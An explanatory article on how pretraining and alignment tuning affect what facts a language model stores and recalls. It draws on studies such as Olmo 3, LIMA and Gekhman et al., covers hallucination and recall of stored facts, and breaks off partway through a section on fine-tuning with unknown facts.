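# Can alignment tuning teach a language model new facts, and why do knowledge cutoffs persist?

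## What do pretraining and alignment tuning each do to a model?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Its abilities without outside help depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

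Developers adjust those weights in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Alignment tuning, which engineers also call post-training, uses far less data to turn the base model into one that answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, states the standard view that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and the later stages give it behaviour. This is roughly what usually happens in current practice, but nothing in the training mathematics divides knowledge from behaviour in this way.

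### The stages in order

The companies behind the best-known chat models publish little about training, so the numbers have to come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions.

The pretraining text for Olmo 3 is mostly web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with academic PDFs, computer code and mathematical pages added. The team discarded most of the raw crawl; removing duplicates alone cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The team then trained the model on a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. At each position, training slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Building the base model took over 90 per cent of the project's computing power.

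Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. Olmo 3's mix leans towards mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, with some worked reasoning and chat-style instructions. The model then trains further on long documents. People disagree about what mid-training is for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, not to teach it new knowledge, and gives its typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens. Olmo 3's scores give slight reason to doubt that account of its purpose. Over mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 62.3 to 66.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The rise may come from new facts, better use of old ones, or practice at multiple-choice questions, and we can't tell which from an exam score.

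Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of alignment tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers to prompts. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. SFT for each version used a little over two million examples, covering chat, mathematics, code, safety and other areas. Other language models wrote many of the answers, and an answer from GPT-4.1 can easily contain facts that a 7-billion-parameter base model never learned.

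Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The Olmo team often made such pairs without any judge, by taking the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a very small model. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

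averaged over the pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $|y|$ an answer's length in tokens; $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model as it stood before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: make the chosen answer more probable than it used to be, by a wider margin than the rejected one.

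Reinforcement learning trains on prompts and a way of scoring replies, such as another language model acting as judge or a program that checks a sum. It uses no example answers. For each prompt $x$, Olmo 3 writes a group of eight replies, and each reply $y_i$ gets a score $r(x, y_i)$. Learning is driven by the reply's advantage, $A_i = r(x, y_i) - \text{mean}(r)$, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

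*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a newer and much larger open model trained with similar stages in a different order. Its flagship goes through reinforcement learning first and finishes with SFT.

| Stage | Olmo 3 | K2-Horizon flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training, with long documents | 150 to 200 billion tokens | about 1.9 trillion tokens |
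| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.4 billion tokens (7B Instruct), about 45 billion (Think) | 330 billion tokens |
| Preference training | 150,000 to 260,000 pairs | none |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts (Think), 171,950 (Instruct) | five separately trained domain experts, merged |

### The same loss on different text

Write a training document as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after the tokens before it. Pretraining minimises the next-token loss

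$$L_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

averaged over the whole collection. A token to which the model had already given probability 1 costs nothing, and an improbable one costs a lot. For supervised fine-tuning, with prompt $x$ and target answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets the pretraining and fine-tuning objectives side by side, as quantities to maximise. If the prompt and answer are treated as one document, the only difference is that fine-tuning leaves the prompt's terms out of the sum. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, only 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion fine-tuning tokens count towards the loss; the rest are system messages, user turns and tool output.

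The loss formula therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning facts during fine-tuning. If lowering this loss on web pages can teach a model that Paris is in France, then lowering it on a dialogue can in principle teach it where a hamlet is. Any difference between fine-tuning and pretraining must come from the amount, variety or format of the text.

Pretraining uses far more data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but a fine-tuning set can still be big enough to hold an encyclopaedia, though developers fill it with other things. Olmo 3 saw about 1,700 tokens in pretraining for every token of Instruct fine-tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT is poorly suited to teaching new knowledge because a model needs extensive evidence to learn a fact reliably and the stage is comparatively small. Two comparisons weaken that argument. At K2-Horizon's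 scale, the ratio falls to about 46 to one, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up only 2.5 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, less than the 3.4 billion tokens of its Instruct fine-tuning.

Variety in wording and context probably matters more. A well-known fact appears in Wikipedia and across the web in news items, lists, obituaries and forum arguments, with different wording and surrounding text each time. A fact in a fine-tuning set may well appear in only one example, which is repeated unchanged on each pass through the data (Olmo 3's SFT makes two passes).

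The text also differs in format. Fine-tuning text is a question followed by an assistant's reply, and only the reply counts towards the loss. The model therefore learns to produce the answer from the question but gets no practice producing the question's subject from the answer.

### Where is Benedict located?

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" The target answer is "Hubbard County", which is in Minnesota, but the model's answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. It never produced the right answer under repeated prompting, so they classed the fact as Unknown.

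Suppose that someone puts this pair into a fine-tuning set, and suppose, with invented numbers, that "Hubbard" and "County" are one token each, that the model gives "Hubbard" a probability of one in ten thousand after the question, and that it gives "County" nine in ten after "Hubbard". The loss is then

$$-\ln(0.0001) - \ln(0.9) \approx 9.2 + 0.1 = 9.3.$$

For "Where is Paris located?", with "France" at 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. Training pushes up the target token's raw score in proportion to one minus its current probability, which is almost 1 for "Hubbard" and 0.05 for "France". The example for which the model has no basis therefore changes the weights much more than the one it already gets right.

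The formula has no term for whether the model had grounds for its answer, and none that rewards caution. If the base model had leaned towards "I don't know", the probability of "Hubbard" as the first word would have been even lower. The loss would then have been higher, and training would have pushed the model away from the cautious reply more strongly.

Two different changes to the weights would reduce the loss. Training could link Benedict to Hubbard County, or it could make the model more likely to name some plausible county whenever a question has the form "Where is X located?". Becker and colleagues argue that factual fine-tuning examples in general both show the model how to answer and require it to make claims, so when it lacks the knowledge behind those claims, it can still learn to guess. Experiments are needed to determine which change dominates. Real fine-tuning data can include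 facts the base model lacks, because human annotators and other language models write the target answers, usually without checking what the base model already contains.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would rarely have a correct answer about Benedict to reinforce. With the probabilities above, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight replies would contain "Hubbard County". In all the other groups, every reply scores zero, so the average and every advantage are also zero, and the model learns nothing. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups before the update. *What Broke & Why* describes this limit when it says that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Preference training falls somewhere between the two. If the chosen answer in a pair is "Hubbard County", the objective raises its probability. Gekhman and colleagues remark that DPO may add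 new knowledge in this way, though they did not test it.

### Stored, recalled, stated

A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or search results. Scores can be much higher when the model can look things up. On a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 3.3 per cent closed-book and 79.2 per cent with a search engine and a browser.

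A knowledge cutoff is the developer-published date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. For example, Olmo 3's web crawl stops at 31 December 2024, so its base model has almost no knowledge of 2025 in its weights.

People call a false closed-book answer a hallucination, but the word covers two different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Gekhman and colleagues use it for wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues use it for any claim that contradicts the facts, though they worry mainly about guesses at facts the model never learned, such as "Louisiana" for Benedict. If training on Benedict led the same model to misplace Paris, that would be a hallucination in Gekhman's sense.

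A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model's weights lack the fact or hold it but the question fails to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate these two cases without looking inside the model, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded, or stored, if the model can supply it when shown the original passage up to the answer, in more than half of the gradable attempts on at least one of two versions of that task. It counts as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four plain questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

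By this measure, the strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not produce directly. The high storage figure may not carry over to facts that Wikipedia leaves out, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose pretraining text. Among Wikipedia facts, the strongest models had stored popular ones only a few percentage points more often than rare ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. For facts of this kind, failing a closed-book question is therefore weak evidence that a model has not stored the answer.

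Tuning also affects whether a model answers at all. Becker and colleagues asked models for biographies of 500 people. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen 3 4B declined 243 times. When they tuned the corresponding base model in the ordinary way on 3,468 crowd-written dialogues, it declined 4 times. The comparison is loose because Alibaba's tuning was far more extensive, but refusal counts directly measure how often a model declines to answer, and tuning evidently changes that a great deal.

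The distinction between storing facts and producing them helps explain some puzzling test scores. On PopQA, a closed-book test of facts about people, places and works, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 16.5 per cent after SFT, 20.7 after preference training and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. Repeated runs of this test usually differ by a fraction of a point, so these changes are too large to be noise. Over the same three stages, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.7 to 44.3. It is unlikely that a few hundred thousand preference pairs, mostly about chat, code and mathematics, added four points' worth of trivia to the weights and that the next stage removed it all. Some knowledge may have been lost, but most of the movement probably comes from changes in what the model can recall and which answers it gives.

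## Does alignment tuning only bring out what pretraining stored?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining. On this view, tuning adds hardly anything to what the model has stored and only selects the "subdistribution of formats" that suits a conversation with a user. For example, a base model can already write like an exam paper, a forum argument or a helpful expert, and tuning gets it to write like the expert.

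### One thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 400 of the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in a uniform helpful tone. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens.

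Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of the leading chat models of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Claude's in 46 per cent and Google Bard's in 58 per cent. The figure was 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback. LIMA also beat a version of its base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

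LIMA was tuned on 750,000 tokens of recipes, love poems and forum answers. That is too little to account for the range of things it could discuss, so nearly all of its knowledge must have come from pretraining. This shows only that a good assistant can do without new facts from tuning. The experiment didn't test whether tuning could supply them, because crowd workers just said which answer they preferred, and nobody asked the model a list of factual questions before and after tuning.

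Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer questions, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. Across 1,000 prompts, Llama 2 and its chat version agreed on the top token at 77.7 per cent of positions, and the chat version's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2 per cent. Where the models differed, the tuned model's choices were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organise an answer or begin a refusal. In an answer about dog breeds, the word "Chihuahua" was already the base model's first choice.

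These averages are weaker evidence about facts than they look. The correctness of a 200-word answer may depend on one name, and if tuning changed only that name, over 99 per cent of the tokens would be unchanged. The base model also predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding words, which may already have narrowed down the answer.

Their second experiment avoids both problems because it doesn't change the weights. They put a general instruction and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's question and let the base model continue. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5 on several qualities. With this prompt, which they named URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. It also scored higher on factual accuracy, 4.50 to 4.29. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored slightly below its chat version, 4.33 to 4.47. Three examples,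 one of them about renewable energy, can't have given the model much information about the other topics in the test, so whatever it got right there came from pretraining. Lin and colleagues thought that tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

### Skills, and a hundred news events

The first serious objection was about measurement. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's own instructions to judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent. A judge can evidently reward an agreeable style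 so heavily that wrong answers hardly matter, which considerably weakens the preference results of 2023 as evidence.

They also varied the number of fine-tuning examples and sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, much as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 math problems. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where the constant $b$ differs for each task and model.

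School mathematics requires very few facts, so this counts against the hypothesis's claim about abilities but doesn't test its claim about knowledge. To test knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the base model's training data ended. They wrote two questions about each event. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other needed one more step, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

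| Llama 3 8B, questions right out of 100 | Direct | With one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 12 |
| Tuned to reason in steps, no news | 32 | 27 |
| Base model, then fine-tuned on the events | 65 | 37 |
| Tuned to reason, then fine-tuned on the events | 81 | 55 |
| Tuned to reason, event placed in the prompt | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after fine-tuning prove little, because the direct questions were the training prompts. But the score on the two-step questions, which were not used in training, rose from 27 to 55. Supervised fine-tuning had added information about these events to the weights, and the model could use it to answer new questions. With only 100 questions, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a gain this large is hard to explain by style. The strict claim that models learn facts only in pretraining is therefore false. Surprisingly, tuning on reasoning examples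 that contained no recent news raised the direct score from 8 to 32 (second row of the table). Some of those answers may be good guesses, and the model may have seen some of the events in pretraining but been unable to use that information before tuning.

A further objection is that some of the improvement from tuning depends on changes deeper in the model. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) adjusted only the base model's last layer, which turns its finished internal representation into token scores, to match the tuned model's outputs as closely as possible. They left the earlier layers unchanged. In Llama 2, this recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78 per cent of the improvement on TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and 58 per cent of the improvement in mathematics. In one example, the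 model with the new last layer set out a bakery bill line by line but added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894. The fully tuned model got the correct total, 694. Most of the gain in truthful answers thus needed no change to how the model processes a question, but some of it did.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

These disputes go on partly because "knowledge", "abilities" and "superficial" have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

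$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. The model and the standard software libraries don't count. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

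Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the length of a paragraph of plain text, brought the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model to 72.2 per cent on school mathematics. Without such a program, no base model in the study scored above 29.6 per cent. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best scores required longer programs. The smaller Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its peak in mathematics, but after its regular alignment tuning, going beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of tuning, because the tuning data already included training problems for the same test.

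The definition also accounts for the finding that a few examples don't bring a model to its best score. The hypothesis now applies to a particular target score, and a higher target may need a longer program. But the definition doesn't separate style from facts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test factual recall, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the model gave "Hubbard County" a probability of about 0.00009 as the location of Benedict. Supplying that answer takes $\log_2(1/0.00009) \approx 13.4$ bits. At that rate, 4,358 bits would hold the answers to about 325 such questions, not counting the bits needed to record which answer belongs to which question. By this measure, learning a few hundred facts the model has never seen is as "superficial" as learning to do school mathematics.

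A program that gets a model to work through sums properly doesn't need to be longer for a million sums than for a hundred. Unrelated facts share almost nothing, so 100,000 of them take about 1.3 million bits and a million take ten times that. Tuning can therefore be small and still teach facts, as long as there aren't many of them.

### What a reward can teach

All of this concerns prompts and supervised fine-tuning, where someone writes the answer for the model. In reinforcement learning, the model has to come up with the answer itself, and the training program only scores it.

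As the Benedict example showed, the model learns nothing from a group of eight replies that are all wrong, not even that "Louisiana" was wrong. If each reply is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains at least one right answer is $1-(1-p)^8$. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a single right reply has an advantage of $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$ and each of the others has $-0.125$, so training pushes the model towards the right answer.

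Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, estimated how many successful groups it takes to learn something this way. They trained small models from scratch on a puzzle in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. Across 400 training runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% when a run could expect about 10 groups with at least one winning switch, 50% at about 35 groups, and 90% at about 80. The table applies the figure of 35 to a single factual question, at the model's starting probability.

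| Chance of the right answer per reply | Chance that a group of eight contains it | Groups needed for 35 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57 per cent | about 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7 per cent | about 450 |
| 0.00009 ("Hubbard County") | 0.07 per cent | about 49,000 |

The last row comes to nearly 400,000 replies for one hamlet. The figure of 35 comes from a puzzle, so only the proportions in the table deserve any trust. If anything, they understate how hard facts are to learn. In one of the puzzle runs, a model learned to use the new tool on an obstacle where it had never tried it, because it had picked up the general habit of switching. No general habit would let a model infer Benedict's county from the counties of other hamlets.

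The same contrast holds for the information in each example. A supervised example containing "Hubbard County" delivers the full 13.4 bits at once. A right-or-wrong verdict on one reply carries, on average,

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.0013 \text{ bits}$$

when $p$ is 0.00009, which is about ten thousand times less. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives the corresponding result for the weights.

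*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* analyses a basic learning rule under which a token's expected update is proportional to its current probability, so answers the model rarely produces gain least.

Rewards can teach a model a new fact when there are few possible answers, because the model can guess the right one. If the question had been which US state Benedict is in, a blind guess would be right about once in 50 tries, and about 15 per cent of groups would contain "Minnesota". Training would reinforce the lucky guess exactly as it reinforces a faint memory. However, the model can learn this way only about the questions it trains on.

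Training with rewards makes a model better at producing facts it already has. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights on closed-book questions, rewarded them only for correctness, and told them to answer without reasoning first. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so a better test score could not come from facts learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 23.5 to 31.4 per cent on PopQA. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data brought both scores to 29.5 per cent, which was little change on Natural Questions but a gain on PopQA.

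The pattern of gains also suggests that training improved recall of facts the model had already stored. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the model before training it. Of the questions the model first got wrong, training corrected about 84 per cent when at least 65 of the samples were right, about 52 per cent when 9 to 16 were right, and only 6 to 13 per cent when none was. After training, the model did as well in one or two attempts as it had in 16 or 32 before. Even before training, it could usually find the same answers when given 256 attempts.

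Training only on questions whose answers had never appeared in 128 samples, about 18 per cent of the data, produced about 83 per cent of the full gain. This is consistent with the table above because many of those answers are merely uncommon. An answer with a probability of 1 in 200 has a better than even chance of not appearing in 128 samples, but it will still appear occasionally over a long training run. On SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4 or 5 per cent, no training method helped much.

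In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on the TriviaQA question set, letting it reason before answering. Its score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent on a lenient measure, which counts a reply as correct if it contains the right answer. Its exact-match score rose from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent, so much of the exact-match gain came from the model learning to put its answers in the expected form. The lenient score rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which the model had not been trained on, and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 on SimpleQA.

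### Facts that models hold and don't produce

If training on some facts improves the recall of others, the model's weights must already have contained those other facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts directly in three open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them.

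They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to question $q$, and $S$ is some way of scoring answers, then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right],$$

the share of pairs in the right order. One kind of score uses only the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The other kind comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have brought in the test facts itself. Knowledge is hidden when the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the output.

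One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, while the probe did so in all eight.

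On average across models and question types, the probe's score was 40 per cent higher than the best output-based score, though the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 tries. Reinforcement learning would have had almost no correct answers to reinforce on those questions.

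However, ranking answers is easier than producing one. Picking the right company out of six takes under 3 bits of information, while naming it unprompted may take many more. A probe could succeed because the weights hold a loose association between the B58 and buses. Some of this hidden knowledge may therefore be partial, and calling it a stored fact overstates how complete it is.

The Wikipedia experiment by Calderon and colleagues is a harder test, since the model has to write the missing fact itself when shown the passage leading up to it. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion weights, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85 to 23 per cent, but the share they had stored and couldn't recall rose, reaching 40 per cent without reasoning. However, the experiment's standard for "known" is much stricter than its standard for "stored", which would produce some gap between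 the two even in a model with merely patchy recall.

Questions that reverse the order of the original text give a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the text's order and 74 per cent when it was reversed. When the models only had to choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder. The models had evidently stored the link between the two names in both directions, and the difficulty was in producing one name from the other.

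Reasoning before answering closes part of this gap, which is surprising because the questions need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised that share for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. More varied guessing could explain part of this gain, but accuracy on a single attempt also rose, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent.

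Two experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest how reasoning helps a model recall facts. The first replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on a checked version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on simple questions about people and things. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The filler contains no information about the question, so the additional right answers must have come from the weights, and the extra tokens gave the model more computation to find them.

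In the second experiment, the researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, the model without reasoning named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly named Birendra when given its own list of the earlier kings.

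The method works less well when the intermediate facts are wrong. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4 per cent of reasoning traces with only true facts ended in a right answer, against 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question.

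### What it means to lack a fact

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its weights. It may answer correctly on the next try. It may fail in 1,000 tries but give the right answer after reasoning, or complete the training sentence in which the fact first appeared. Even if it does none of these, a probe may find enough of a trace to pick the answer from a list. There is good reason to say that the weights lack the fact only if all of these tests fail, and even then a better probe or prompt might find it.

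How much this matters depends on the model and the kind of fact. In *Inside-Out*, the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters never produced a right answer to 56 per cent of the questions, and the probe found the answer in roughly one in six of those cases. For models of that size, never producing an answer is a fair but imperfect sign that the model hasn't stored it. It is a poor sign for the largest models and facts from Wikipedia, because those models have stored nearly all of those facts. Reasoning helps to distinguish facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that models built for reasoning used it to recover at most 20 per cent of the facts that had failed the storage test, but a far larger share of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

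The 2024 fine-tuning study by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues used repeated prompting to decide which facts were Unknown to a base model. The model placed Benedict in Louisiana, but it may still have stored the correct answer, Hubbard County, in a form that a plain question couldn't retrieve. If it answers correctly after fine-tuning, the training may have added the fact to the weights or made a stored fact retrievable, and the answer would be the same in either case.

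## What happens when fine-tuning examples contain facts the model does not know?

Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024. They sorted facts by how well a base model knew them, then varied how many unfamiliar facts went into the fine-tuning set.

### Four grades of knowledge

The facts came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and works. The model was a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family.

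A base model's answer depends a good deal on the text before the question, so Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten different prompts. Each prompt contained four random solved examples to show the expected form. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer, which always uses the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, which can also use less probable tokens. They then categorized each fact by which of its 170 answers were right.

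| Category | Rule | Example and correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
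| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts together make up the Known facts. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to about 169,000 questions. For Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, 20 per cent of the facts were HighlyKnown, 22 per cent MaybeKnown, 15 per cent WeaklyKnown and 42 per cent Unknown.

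The "Unknown" label can include facts the model weakly knows. The sampling used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and then rescales, making unlikely answers rarer. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 1 in 100, the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 1 in 2, and the rest is spread thinly over many other tokens. At this temperature, the right answer comes up about once in 2,500 tries, and the chance of seeing it among 160 samples is only about 6 per cent, so the test will usually label the fact Unknown. Still, the label predicts behaviour well. However Gekhman and colleagues tuned the model, it never got more than about 3 per cent of the Unknown test questions right.

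### A training set of fixed size

Gekhman and colleagues kept each training set at 6,142 questions with answers and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. The questions covered 12 relations, such as where a place is or what its capital is. The test questions asked about the same relations but different facts, so fine-tuning couldn't supply the answers. The score therefore measures how well the tuned model uses what it learned in pretraining.

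They measured each model at two points. The first, early stopping, was when accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. The second, convergence, was after 50 passes, when the model had learned practically the whole training set, including the Unknown facts.

Because the size of each training set is fixed, every Unknown example replaces a Known one. A low score could therefore mean that the Unknown examples did harm, or just that the model had too few useful examples. To distinguish between these explanations, the team also trained on each set with its Unknown examples removed and not replaced.

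### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

When half of the examples were Unknown, the model learned them far more slowly than the Known half. By the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones.

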